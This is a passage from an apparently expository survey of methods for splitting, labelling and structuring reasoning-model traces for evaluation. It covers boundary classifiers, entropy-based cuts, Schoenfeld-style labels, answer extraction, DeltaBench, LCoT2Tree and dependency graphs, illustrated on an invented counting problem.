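Division by DeepSeek-V3 came last, or tied for last, for every model, but it never trailed either paragraph rule by more than one problem. The rule based on signal words and length beat it more convincingly, by one to five problems. However, each score may come from a single run, because all twenty published percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems, which would be unlikely for averages over many runs.

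The system is also very sensitive to the cutoff of 0.7. On the previous year's competition problems, AIME24, the 7B model solved 66.7% with a cutoff of 0.70 and only 43.3% with 0.69 or 0.71. The process reward model gives different pieces slightly different scores, and such small differences can evidently change the results a great deal. If Zhang and colleagues chose the cutoff while using their own division rule, the other three rules were at a disadvantage.

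The comparison gives little reason to think that model-made boundaries are worse for evaluation, because it measured how well one system solved problems, and nobody checked whether the boundaries were in sensible places. It does show that better understanding of the text doesn't automatically produce better results. A language model also takes longer to run than a rule, but Zhang and colleagues still used DeepSeek-V3 to count the separate ideas in finished traces, where the extra time matters less.

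### A small classifier trained on human boundaries

Another option is to have people mark boundaries in a set of traces and train a small model to imitate them. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) does this for a system that looks up documents while a model is reasoning. The system checks after each step whether the model needs outside information, so it has to detect where steps end.

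Three annotators marked 2,847 traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written in answer to factual questions. Their instructions were to place a boundary where the model:

- completes an inference and moves to a new claim, question or strategy,
- uses a word such as "therefore" or "however" to signal a move of that kind, or
- finishes a stretch of checking or backtracking.

They were told not to mark every sentence and, when in doubt, to prefer fewer and more coherent segments. The second instruction counts a signal word only if the reasoning shifts, so it is narrower than the signal-word rules described earlier. The resulting segments averaged 127 tokens, compared with 23 for single sentences.

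The classifier is a three-layer transformer, tiny compared with most language models. It reads the trace in windows of 128 tokens, moving forward 64 tokens at a time, and estimates how likely a boundary is at each point. It bases these estimates on signal words, phrases that complete an inference, changes of topic, punctuation and layout. On 412 traces held out from training, it had a boundary F1 of 94.2%. F1 combines the share of predicted boundaries that match a human one with the share of human boundaries that the classifier finds, and is high only if both are high.

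Guo and colleagues also removed each type of evidence in turn. Removing signal words lowered F1 by 3.4 points, the largest drop for any type, while removing punctuation and layout lowered it by only 0.8. Signal words are therefore useful, but the classifier can find most boundaries without them, unlike a method that relies on a word list.

To see whether the classifier worked elsewhere, they tried it on traces from a different model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, answering questions from three other datasets.

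| Dataset | Traces | Boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (training source) | 412 | 94.2 |
| HotpotQA | 15 | 92.7 |
| MuSiQue | 15 | 91.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 15 | 91.2 |

The drop is small, but it was measured on only fifteen traces, containing about 120 to 130 segments, all marked by a single annotator. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the two models probably organize their traces in similar ways. All four datasets consist of factual questions. Mathematical traces, with their equations and lists of cases, would be a much harder test of transfer.

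Length is also a problem. Guo and colleagues designed their system for traces of 12,000 to 25,000 tokens, but the traces in their main test averaged about 1,200 tokens (9.4 segments of 127 tokens each). Longer traces wouldn't overload the classifier, which reads only 128 tokens at once, but they may contain kinds of transition that the annotators rarely saw.

A classifier is attractive for evaluation because it outputs only positions, so it cannot alter the trace, and with fixed weights it will always cut the same trace in the same places. It therefore avoids both problems Wang and colleagues raised and comes closest to the dedicated segmenter they wanted. However, annotating the training data is expensive, and someone might have to repeat it for mathematics or for a model with a different style.

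### Cutting where the model hesitated

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. The methods in this group use those probabilities and ignore what the text means. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) takes the probability of the token that the model chose as its confidence at that point,

c_i = p(y_i | x, y_{<i})

where x is the problem, y_i is the chosen token and y_{<i} is everything written before it. A boundary goes wherever c_i falls below a threshold τ. The threshold comes from the confidences in a large sample of solutions, and is low enough that only a small share of tokens fall below it. The reasoning behind this is that most tokens are nearly forced by what came before. At the few that aren't, the model could have taken the solution somewhere else.

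EDU-PRM, a process reward model from the same year, relies on entropy instead. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the possible next tokens v:

H_i = −Σ_v p_i(v) ln p_i(v)

It is 0 when one token is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. A boundary goes where the entropy is high.

The two measures usually agree, but they can differ. The next table uses made-up probabilities for four points in the invented trace, with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and an entropy threshold of 1.0.

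| Point in the trace | Probability of the chosen token | Probabilities of the alternatives | Entropy | Cut by confidence? | Cut by entropy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Factor", after "That is slow." | 0.40 | 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | Yes | Yes |
| "n", after "n² + n =" | 0.45 | 0.35, 0.20 | 1.05 | Yes | Yes |
| "66", after "33 + 33 =" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | No | No |
| "Check", at the start of paragraph 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.33 | Yes | No |

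In the first row, both measures detect the change of plan that every signal word in the previous section missed. In the last row, the model wrote "Check" although it had given a very high probability to something else, probably the answer. Confidence detects this unlikely choice, but entropy stays low because most of the probability was on one option.

The usual objection to these methods is that they can cut through an equation. In the second row, the boundary leaves "n² + n =" at the end of one segment and "n(n+1)" at the start of the next. How much this matters depends on the purpose. A process reward model reads everything up to the boundary, so it can still estimate whether the solution is on course, and the moment before the factoring may be a very informative place to score. But a person or language model that has to label each segment right or wrong can't judge half an equation. The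 easiest fix is to move each cut back to the start of its sentence, as Yue and colleagues did with signal words.

Uncertainty about wording is harder to deal with. If a model is equally likely to begin a sentence with "So", "Thus" or "Hence", the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. That is higher than at any point in the table, although the choice doesn't affect the mathematics. Conversely, when a model confidently makes a false claim, entropy is low, so the claim may fall in the middle of a long segment with no boundary to mark it.

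These methods also require access to the token probabilities. Guo and colleagues point out that techniques based on token probabilities or internal attention cannot run on models that return only finished text, such as OpenAI's o1, so they avoided such signals in their own system. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can save the probabilities during generation or recompute them later by running the same model over the trace. An evaluator can also run an open-weight model over a trace that a different model wrote, but the boundaries then mark the places that were hard for the open-weight model to predict, which may not be where the original model was uncertain.

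## Labelling what each segment does, and locating answers and checks

After cutting a trace into segments, an evaluator has to record what each one does. The most developed set of labels comes from research on how people solve mathematics problems.

### Schoenfeld's episodes

Alan Schoenfeld, a researcher in mathematics education, recorded hundreds of hours of students thinking aloud while working on unfamiliar problems. In *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985), he divided their work into episodes of reading, analysis, planning, implementation, exploration and verification. Students often failed even though they knew the mathematics. Many read the problem and started trying things without first analysing it or making a plan. A later version of the theory added monitoring, for moments when solvers comment on their own progress.

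In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied these episodes to DeepSeek-R1. They collected the model's responses to 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and labelled 38 of the responses by hand, a total of 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences.

They labelled each trace at two levels because one activity can contain another, as when a model plans how to carry out a check. Paragraphs get one of three labels:

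- General, for the main line of the first attempt.
- Explore, for leaving that line to try an idea that may not work.
- Verify, for checking a result.

Each sentence then gets one of seven labels, Schoenfeld's six episodes plus Monitor. A sentence that plans a check is labelled Plan, and the paragraph containing it is labelled Verify.

Much of the same team then built ThinkARM, a larger system described in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025). They used it to label 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while working on 100 olympiad-level problems. They dropped the paragraph labels to keep the method simple and added an eighth sentence label, Answer. The table applies the eight labels to the invented trace.

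| Label | What the sentence does | Paragraphs in the invented trace |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Restates the problem without inferring anything | 1 |
| Analyze | Recalls theory or draws a firm inference, without concrete calculation | 5, 6 |
| Plan | Commits to a next step | 3 ("Factor instead") |
| Implement | Calculates, substitutes or lists cases | 2, 4, 7, 8, 9 |
| Explore | Suggests an idea tentatively | None |
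| Verify | Judges whether a result or method is correct, effective or simple | 3 ("That is slow"), 10 |
| Monitor | Marks a pause or hesitation, with no content of its own | None |
| Answer | States an answer to the problem, provisional or final | 11 |

The trace contains an abandoned attempt, but no sentence counts as Explore because the label depends on tentative wording such as "maybe we can try". The model used no such wording when it started its list in paragraph 2.

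Several sentences fit two labels. "That is slow" sounds like Monitor, but Li and colleagues count evaluating a method as Verify, so a count of Verify sentences in ThinkARM will include some that don't check any result. Paragraph 4, n² + n = n(n+1), is Implement here because the model is manipulating symbols. The SAT study's instructions, however, put a similar sentence under Analyze, in which the model states the equation of a line it has just worked out. The two studies' figures for analysis are therefore not directly comparable.

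Paragraph 9 is the most important case for an evaluator. "33 + 33 = 66" is a calculation that also gives the answer to the problem. Under ThinkARM's instructions, conclusions that follow from a calculation count as Implement, but Answer also covers provisional answers. In the table I applied the first rule, so anyone who searches for the first Answer label will find paragraph 11 and miss that the model had already reached its result in paragraph 9.

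### How reliable the labels are

For the SAT study, two of the researchers labelled five traces, revised their instructions where these were unclear, and then trained three annotators to label the rest. Li and colleagues compared these labels with GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 matched the human label on 59.5% of sentences with only a basic prompt, and on 68.1% with the full instructions and some examples.

The same setup scored 80.5% on the 30% of the data held out for testing smaller classifiers. If both figures are right, GPT-4.1 matched only about 63% of the remaining labels. That gap is too large for a random split to produce by chance, and the paper does not explain it.

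For ThinkARM, the researchers hand-labelled the traces for nine problems and compared four models with the human labels. Each model received the instructions, the problem and the earlier sentences with their labels, and had to give a short reason for every choice. GPT-5 did best, with 86.3% agreement and a Cohen's κ of 0.83. This statistic adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

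Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the annotators had labelled at random while using each label as often as they actually did. These results imply a p_e of about 0.20.

Neither study reports how often two human annotators agreed. If annotators agree on only 88% of sentences, GPT-5 is close to the best possible score, but if they agree on 97%, it makes many avoidable mistakes.

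A high overall score can also hide large errors on one label. GPT-4.1 matched 86.1% of the human labels in ThinkARM, almost the same as GPT-5, but the two models differed greatly on verification. Human annotators marked 1,148 sentences as Verify, GPT-5 marked 1,249 and GPT-4.1 marked only 855. Someone measuring how much a model checks its work would find 46% more checking with GPT-5 as the annotator than with GPT-4.1. (These counts come from tables that add up to 7,799 sentences, although the paper gives the size of the hand-labelled set as 7,067.)

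### What labelled traces look like

In the ThinkARM traces, reading, analysis and planning tend to be most common early on, implementation tends to peak in the middle, and verification tends to increase towards the end. This fits the results of TRACES, in which Belkhiter and colleagues tagged steps by type and found that checking and restated conclusions become more common after a model could already have given the right answer.

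Reasoning models also use their tokens differently from other models. Implement accounted for 36% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens, Analyze for 31%, Verify for 10% and Explore for 9%. For Qwen-2.5-32B, which is not a reasoning model, the shares were 46% for Implement, 3% for Verify and less than 1% for Explore. Li and colleagues could see only the final responses of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. These contained about as little exploration and checking as the responses of ordinary models, which is further evidence that a final response is a poor substitute for the trace.

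The proportions can depend heavily on the problem. In its reasoning mode, Qwen-3-32B used 11% of its tokens on Verify for the olympiad-level problems but 56% for a sample of grade-school problems. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such jump, so this seems to be specific to Qwen-3-32B rather than a general effect of easy problems.

Li and colleagues also looked for patterns associated with correct answers in 500 traces. Traces with a large share of exploration were more often wrong. Exploration followed by monitoring or analysis was associated with correct answers, and exploration followed directly by verification with wrong ones. These are correlations, and the statistical model did not include problem difficulty, so hard problems could cause both more exploration and more wrong answers.

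### Finding labels in the text

Schoenfeld's labels come from a theory about people, so they may not be the natural categories for a model's reasoning. Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, tried to find categories without choosing them in advance. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning, and processed them as follows:

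1. Take the first three words of every sentence, such as "let me verify".
2. Keep an opening if it appears in at least 100 traces and three benchmarks and contains only common words. This left 5,464 openings.
3. Use a small language model to represent the meaning of each opening as a list of numbers, and group similar openings.
4. Try between six and eleven groups, and choose the number for which the groups best match the judgments of a separate language model.

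The result was seven groups, which Lee and colleagues call operators: Initiating ("let me think"), Qualifying ("but the problem"), Grounding ("looking at"), Inferring ("so the answer"), Hypothesizing ("so perhaps"), Backtracking ("wait no") and Constraining ("so we need"). A new segment starts at every sentence that begins with one of the accepted openings, so the same list is used to divide the trace and label its segments.

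All seven operators appeared in every model and benchmark. Three language models acting as judges assigned 70 to 76% of new segments to the right group, compared with 14% for guessing. But the judges had seen the most common openings in each group, so they could have scored well by matching the first few words. The test is therefore weak evidence that a segment starting with "wait" reconsiders anything.

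In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,294 Backtracking segments from answers to graduate-level science questions. It judged that 85.4% rechecked a single calculation or claim and only 1.6% abandoned the model's current strategy.

ReasonOps is less useful for finding answers and checks, because neither has its own operator. "Let me verify" belongs to Initiating, along with "let me think", and "thus final answer" belongs to Inferring. A line with no words can't start a segment, so "33 + 33 = 66" would join the segment before it.

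The operators carry some information about correctness. A small model given only the order of the operators ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one for the same problem about 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a method based on counting "wait" and 51% for asking the original model to judge its own trace.

Two of the twelve models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues describe all their traces as raw, but according to AWS's documentation, the Claude 4 models return summaries. For these two models, the operators may partly reflect the summariser's style.

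### Labelling the mathematical strategy

Labelling schemes also vary in how much detail they record. Feng and colleagues (2025) use only two labels, progress and review. At the other extreme, *SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) labels the mathematical strategy, or heuristic, that a model uses. While a Plan label records that the model chose a next step, SHAPE's labels show whether it worked backward, split the problem into cases or argued by contradiction.

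SHAPE has eleven families of heuristics, including one for verification and looking back. Its segments are the longest unbroken stretches of text that support a particular reading, and a segment can have several labels. A segment that uses no heuristic gets a label such as routine computation, repetition or final answer. In the invented trace, paragraph 2 would be labelled experimental exploration, paragraph 9 routine computation, paragraph 10 verification and paragraph 11 final answer.

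Allowing several labels per segment avoids some forced choices. In an example that Song and colleagues made up, a model tries a few cases and then writes that this will take too long. They give the segment two labels, exploring particular cases and reflecting on rigor. Paragraph 2 and the first sentence of paragraph 3 could form one segment with the same two labels.

The extra detail makes labelling harder. Four of the researchers labelled 48 traces, containing 1,598 segments, and agreed on the final labels through discussion. Grok-4.1-Fast came closest to these labels, with an F1 of 77.2%. Qwen3.5-27B, the open-weight model they chose as the default annotator, scored 70.4%.

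Song and colleagues used the labels to study how models handle familiar problems that have been slightly rewritten to need a different method. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of problems after a simple rewrite and 84% after one that required a new method. Its mix of heuristics also changed more when a new method was required, as did those of the other five models. The models were therefore changing their approach, which counts against the explanation that they make mistakes because they simply repeat the method they learned. They may still have reused a particular technique where it didn't apply.

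### Candidate answers and the final answer

An evaluator who wants to know when a model solved a problem has to distinguish the first candidate answer, the last candidate and the declared final answer. In the invented trace, the model proposes only one candidate, 66, in paragraph 9, and declares the same answer in paragraph 11. But suppose it had counted 32 numbers in paragraph 8 and proposed 65, recounted and proposed 66, then written "The answer is 65" by mistake. The first candidate and the final answer would be wrong, but the last candidate would be right. A grader who read only the final answer would not know that the model had corrected its answer before giving the wrong one again.

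An early study of repeated answers, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), divided traces into successive solutions. It drew attention to overthinking, in which a model keeps writing redundant reasoning about a simple problem. This division separates the first solution from everything after it, but the later text can include both a short check and a completely new argument.

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, instead studied the answers a model would give if it continued from different points in its trace. Their method has five stages:

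1. Generate one trace, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. Split it at signal words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm".
3. From the end of each segment, have the same model continue to a final answer.
4. Extract the answer from every continuation.
5. Compare the most frequent of these answers with the final answer of the original trace.

They tested seven open-weight models on the 30 competition problems in each of AIME2024 and AIME2025. The most frequent answer was usually at least as accurate as the original one. The largest gain was 13.3 percentage points, or four of the 30 problems.

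Hammoud and colleagues also measured the spread of answers with base-2 entropy, calculated from the share of continuations that end in each answer rather than from token probabilities. If nine of ten continuations give 66 and one gives 65, the entropy is about 0.47. If the ten are split evenly among five answers, it is 2.32. Entropy was lower on average for problems that the model had answered correctly, so disagreement among the continuations suggests that the model's answer may be wrong.

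The accuracy gains are harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may come from giving the model more tokens to finish. Each call to the model could produce at most 8,192 new tokens, and competition problems often need longer traces. A continuation from late in the trace received another 8,192. Hammoud and colleagues also write that they never saw the most frequent answer be wrong when the original was right, but one model's accuracy fell by 6.7 points on AIME2024, a drop that requires at least two such cases.

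These answers are also not candidate answers, because the model never wrote them in the original trace. They show where the reasoning could have led, but an evaluator has to search the trace itself to find the answers the model proposed.

### How often later reasoning changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, had a language model read each trace line by line and record every line that derived the quantity the question asked for. This method would find paragraph 9 of the invented trace, which a search for "the answer is" would miss. The model only has to identify what the problem asks for, not solve it.

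People checked 426 candidates from 100 traces and judged 94% of them correct. This check gives little information about candidates that the method missed. If the method misses the first candidate in a trace, it will place the model's first answer too late. However, two extraction models and two prompts gave similar results for where the first candidate appeared.

Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection, and classify it by what happens to the answer. A reflection is confirmatory if a correct answer stays correct or a wrong one stays the same, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes correct. In the remaining cases, a correct answer becomes wrong or one wrong answer replaces another.

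They applied this to eight reasoning models and five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 traces per model. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These percentages can understate the value of later reasoning, because a reflection can correct an answer only if the answer is wrong, and many first answers were right. If 20% of a model's first answers are wrong, a gain of 3 percentage points means that later reasoning corrects, on balance, about one error in seven. That may be worth the extra tokens when mistakes have serious consequences.

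The study also found that models proposed more candidates on easy problems than on hard ones. Extensive checking is therefore not a sign that the model found the problem difficult.

Training on traces with more reflections improved accuracy, but mainly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces cut off after the first or sixth candidate answer, keeping total training tokens equal. The longer traces raised average accuracy by about 4 points more than the shorter ones. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this difference, and later corrections for only 0.3.

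### Confirming, correcting and solving again

Comparing answers shows whether the model's answer changed, but not what the model did in between. A confirmatory reflection could be a quick check or a complete second solution. The table shows three things the model might have written in place of paragraph 10. The second row is for a case where the model miscounted in paragraph 8 and first proposed 65.

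| Text after the first candidate | Answer before | Answer after | What the text does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "n = 2, 3, 5, 6 work as predicted." | 66 | 66 | Confirms an earlier result |
| "2, 5, ..., 98 has 33 numbers, not 32, so the total is 66." | 65 | 66 | Corrects an earlier result |
| "Only n ≡ 1 mod 3 fails. That is 34 numbers, and 100 − 34 = 66." | 66 | 66 | Derives the answer again |

An evaluator can identify the correction by the change in the answer. To tell the other two versions apart, the evaluator can check whether each would still produce an answer without the earlier count. The first version would not, because it only tests the rule from paragraph 6. The third version is a second derivation because it would still produce an answer. It also relies on that rule, so it gives independent support to the count but not to the reasoning behind it.

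ThinkARM's labels don't reliably distinguish a quick check from solving the problem again by another method, because its definition of Verify includes both. The two-level scheme from the SAT study works better. An annotator can label a whole paragraph Verify because its purpose is to check the answer, and label its sentences Implement because they calculate something new. A quick check would contain few or no Implement sentences.

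Some checks also come before any candidate answer, so Kang and colleagues' method doesn't count them as reflections. The Backtracking segments in ReasonOps, which mostly recheck a single calculation or claim, may include many of these checks. Under the SAT study's instructions, the sentence "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7" gets the label Analyze, because it checks arithmetic within the working and doesn't begin a separate verification.

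Even a check that comes after the candidate answer may not test it. Paragraph 10 confirms the rule for small values of n but doesn't check how many numbers up to 100 satisfy it. If the model had miscounted in paragraph 8 and proposed 65, the check would still have passed. To know how much a check supports the answer, an evaluator has to find out which earlier steps it tests.

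## Recovering the hierarchy of sub-problems

A flat list of labelled steps does not record which other steps each step uses. For the invented trace, it would not record that the check in paragraph 10 draws on paragraphs 2 and 6. It also gives every step the same rank, and does not show that paragraphs 7 and 8 are two halves of one count, or that the model had dropped its own list by paragraph 4.

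Written proofs have the same problem, and the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a solution in *How to Write a Proof* (1995). He numbers each statement by level as well as position, so ⟨2⟩1 is the first statement at the second level. The proof of a statement is either a short justification or a further list of statements one level down, and a justification names the statements it uses. In this format, the solution in the invented trace looks roughly like this:

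```
⟨1⟩1. n(n+1) is always even.
⟨1⟩2. 3 divides n(n+1) exactly when n ≡ 0 or 2 mod 3.
⟨1⟩3. 66 numbers from 1 to 100 satisfy n ≡ 0 or 2 mod 3.
      ⟨2⟩1. 33 of them are multiples of 3.
      ⟨2⟩2. 33 of them leave a remainder of 2.
      ⟨2⟩3. The total is 66, by ⟨2⟩1 and ⟨2⟩2.
⟨1⟩4. The answer is 66, by ⟨1⟩1, ⟨1⟩2 and ⟨1⟩3.
```

A reader can stop at the first level or continue down to the count. Someone who writes a proof this way already knows the proof, but a model writes its trace while still looking for a solution, so an evaluator has to recover the structure afterwards, including the parts that didn't lead to a solution.

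### Three drawings of one trace

Researchers recover three kinds of structure:

- **Nested sections** group consecutive steps by sub-problem. A section can contain smaller sections.
- **A tree of moves and returns** shows where the model continued a line of work and where it went back to start another. Every node except the first has exactly one parent.
- **A dependency graph** links each step to the earlier steps it uses, and a step can have several parents.

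As nested sections, the invented trace looks like this:

```
Setting up the problem      1
Listing values              2, "That is slow"
Finding which n work        "Factor instead", 4–6
    Divisibility by 2       5
    Divisibility by 3       6
Counting them               7–9
Checking the rule           10
Answering                   11
```

A tree adds the moves between them:

```
1: the problem
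├── 2 and "That is slow": list values
└── "Factor instead" and 4–6: find which n work
    ├── 7–9: count them
    │   └── 11: answer
    └── 10: check the rule
```

The dependency graph is easiest to read as a table. Almost every step uses the problem statement in paragraph 1, so the table lists that paragraph only for steps with no other parent.

| Paragraph | Earlier paragraphs it uses |
|---|---|
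| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 5, 7, 8 |
| 10 | 2, 6 |
| 11 | 9 |

The addition in paragraph 9 uses only the results of paragraphs 7 and 8, but the correctness of the answer, 66, also depends on paragraph 5. Paragraph 6 gives a condition that n must meet, and paragraph 5 guarantees that every n meeting it works, because the product is always even. Without paragraph 5, 66 would be only an upper bound.

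Divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3 are therefore separate sub-problems, and the count uses both. A tree can't show this. The tree above puts both in a single node, which hides that they are separate. If each had its own branch, the count could be attached to only one of them.

### Sections: DeltaBench

Grouping steps into sections makes a long trace easier for people to label. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, used this approach to build DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 labelled traces. They prepared each trace in four stages:

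1. Split it at blank lines.
2. Have GPT-4 identify the first and last step of each section and write a short summary of it.
3. Divide any section of more than 50 steps again.
4. Have people with postgraduate degrees in the relevant subject label each section.

GPT-4 returns only positions and summaries, so it can't change the wording of the trace. The annotators then answer four questions about each section:

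- **Strategy shift:** Does it introduce a new method, and at which step?
- **Usefulness:** Can it help lead to the right answer?
- **Correctness:** Does it contain an error? If so, the annotator gives the number of the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction.
- **Reflection:** Does the model reflect on its work here, and is the reflection correct?

Recording the first wrong step makes an error easy to find even in a long section. Usefulness is harder to judge. In the invented trace, the list of values contributes nothing to the derivation, but the model later uses it for a check, so two careful annotators could disagree about whether the list is useful.

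The traces average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, or roughly 276 tokens per section. Of the traces, 562 are from mathematics, 373 are from programming, and the rest are from the natural sciences and general reasoning. Labelling cost about $15 per trace. Each trace had three initial annotators and two reviewers, but He and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed.

The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. On average, 27% of the sections were redundant, and about 67.8% of the reflections were useless, meaning that they did not lead to the right answer. These figures probably overstate the waste in ordinary traces, because automatic checks had selected traces that were likely to contain errors. Reflections are unlikely to count as useful when the model never reaches the right answer.

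He and colleagues then tested whether other models could find every section with an error. The best, GPT-4-turbo-128k, had an F1 of 40.8%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored 27.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 was 36% worse at finding errors in its own traces than in other models' traces. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

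The best process reward model scored 29.2%, but this depended heavily on the cutoff for marking a section as wrong. In the main test, a section counted as wrong if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. With a cutoff at the lowest 5% of all scores, the same model reached 46.5%, higher than GPT-4-turbo. He et al. consider 46.5% an overestimate because this cutoff forces the model to mark a fixed share of sections as wrong. Even so, these results don't clearly show that prompted language models were better at the task than process reward models.

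Most of the models were better at recognizing calculation errors than strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. That seems natural, since a calculation can be wrong on its own, but a strategy has to be judged against the problem and the alternatives. Sections alone don't record how a strategy relates to either.

### Trees: LCoT2Tree

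Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, wanted to know whether the shape of a trace predicts a correct answer. Their tool, LCoT2Tree, uses DeepSeek-V3 to help build a tree in five stages:

1. Condense the trace into a sketch, a numbered list of its main points.
2. Split the full trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify".
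3. Match each thought to one or more points in the sketch. The number of the point determines how deep the thought goes in the tree.
4. Label each thought as a continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification, compared with the thought before it.
5. Insert the thoughts in order. If a thought belongs deeper than the latest node, it becomes that node's child. Otherwise, the program goes back to the most recent node one level above the thought's position and starts a new branch there.

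A thought that covers several points becomes a chain of several nodes.

The invented trace contains none of the three phrases in stage 2. But suppose the program cut it as in the tree above, and the sketch had four points: understand the problem, find which n work, count them, and answer. The list and the factoring argument both belong to the second point, so they correctly become separate branches. The check also belongs to the second point and starts a third branch. The answer belongs to the fourth point, which is deeper than the latest node, the check, so it becomes the check's child, on a different branch from the count that produced 66.

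A thought's parent in LCoT2Tree may just be the latest node at a suitable depth, so an edge doesn't always mean that one thought depends on another.

The trees can still carry useful information. Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses from each of five reasoning models on each of four benchmarks. They trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input, to tell correct responses from incorrect ones using only their trees. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on response length alone. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1; guessing would score 50%.

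| Benchmark | Length only | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 76.9% | 80.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 69.6% | 73.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 63.0% | 75.9% |

Across all five models, the trees raised average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. The gain was consistently largest on MMLU-Pro, where length is a poor guide.

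Length is a weak baseline, however. The trees also include the labels from stage 4, and a plain list of those labels might do almost as well. In ReasonOps, the order of the operators gave some information about correctness without any tree. Showing that the hierarchy itself helps would require comparing classifiers given the same labels with and without the branches.

Jiang and colleagues also find that over-branching often goes with wrong answers, but problem difficulty could explain this, as it could for exploration in the ThinkARM traces. Branches also help to find abandoned attempts, as in the failed-step fraction and ARBOR's reasoning-state tree.

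### Graphs: choosing the parents of each step

In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a graph because a tree cannot represent merging. They wanted to compare traces that all reach the right answer and decide which has better reasoning.

They first split the traces at blank lines, then merged the fragments so that a new step started only where a paragraph opened with one of a small set of common words, such as "so" or "but". They picked these words by hand for each family of models because their styles differ. The GPT-OSS models, for instance, often open a new sub-goal with "need".

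The program then goes through the steps in order and links each one to its parents:

1. Assemble a pool of candidates. It contains the steps on the path from the first step to the latest one, along with the last step of every other branch.
2. Have DeepSeek-V3.2 choose one or more parents from the pool, based on continuity of meaning and on words that mark a transition.
3. Draw an edge from each chosen parent to the new step.

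After the last step, the program merges every unbranched run of steps into a single node.

The pool keeps the prompts short. If every earlier step were a candidate, DeepSeek-V3.2 would have to read most of a long trace for each new step, which would take a lot of compute and make it more likely to choose badly. But the restriction also has a drawback, which the invented trace illustrates if each paragraph counts as a step and the earlier links match the table above.

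At paragraph 9, the pool contains paragraphs 1, 4, 6 and 8 from the current path and paragraphs 3, 5 and 7 from the ends of other branches. All three correct parents (5, 7 and 8) are available, so the graph can show the merge.

Paragraph 10, however, depends on the list in paragraph 2. The pool omits paragraph 2 because it is neither on the current path nor at the end of its own branch, since paragraph 3 follows it. The nearest candidate is paragraph 3, which contains only a comment that the list is slow. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the pool omits some older steps, but they say that most links in their traces either continue the current path or return to the end of another branch.

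The links determine what the judge reads later. The judge assesses the overall organization from a one-sentence summary of each node and its position in the graph. To assess individual steps, it reads only the steps that state the final answer and all their ancestors, which in the invented trace are paragraphs 1, 4 to 9 and 11. If the program had missed the link from 5 to 9, the judge would not see the parity argument and might criticize the model for leaving it out.

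To test the resulting preferences, Zhang and colleagues gave 400 pairs of traces to human experts, who agreed with the preferences in 90.0% of cases, excluding ties. They also trained a reward model on 103,000 such preferences. When it selected the best of 16 traces from Qwen3-8B, accuracy on AIME24 competition problems was 64.0%, compared with 44.7% for a single trace. The preferences evidently contain useful information, but neither test checked the individual links.

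They also gave the same judge the raw traces without any graph. It rated 232 of 1,497 pairs as ties, which they take as evidence that plain text hides differences in structure. However, the comparison favours the graphs, because the dataset included only pairs for which the graph-based judge had reached a consistent preference, which excluded ties by design.

### Graphs that describe and graphs that measure waste

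*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) also turns traces into graphs without loops, but it aims to describe how models reason. It represents a pattern of reasoning as a characteristic shape in the graph. In the invented trace, for example, the check in paragraph 10 draws on two earlier steps, and no later step uses it.

CoTJudger measures redundancy instead. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, have GPT-5 adjust the boundaries, label each step and identify the steps that state an answer. The program then links almost every step to the one that follows it, whether or not the second uses the first. Three rules add shortcuts:

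- If a step corrects an earlier one, a shortcut bypasses the mistake.
- If a step checks an earlier one and confirms it, a shortcut bypasses the check. If the check fails, the shortcut bypasses the rejected reasoning.
- If a step tries an alternative approach, a shortcut bypasses the previous approach.

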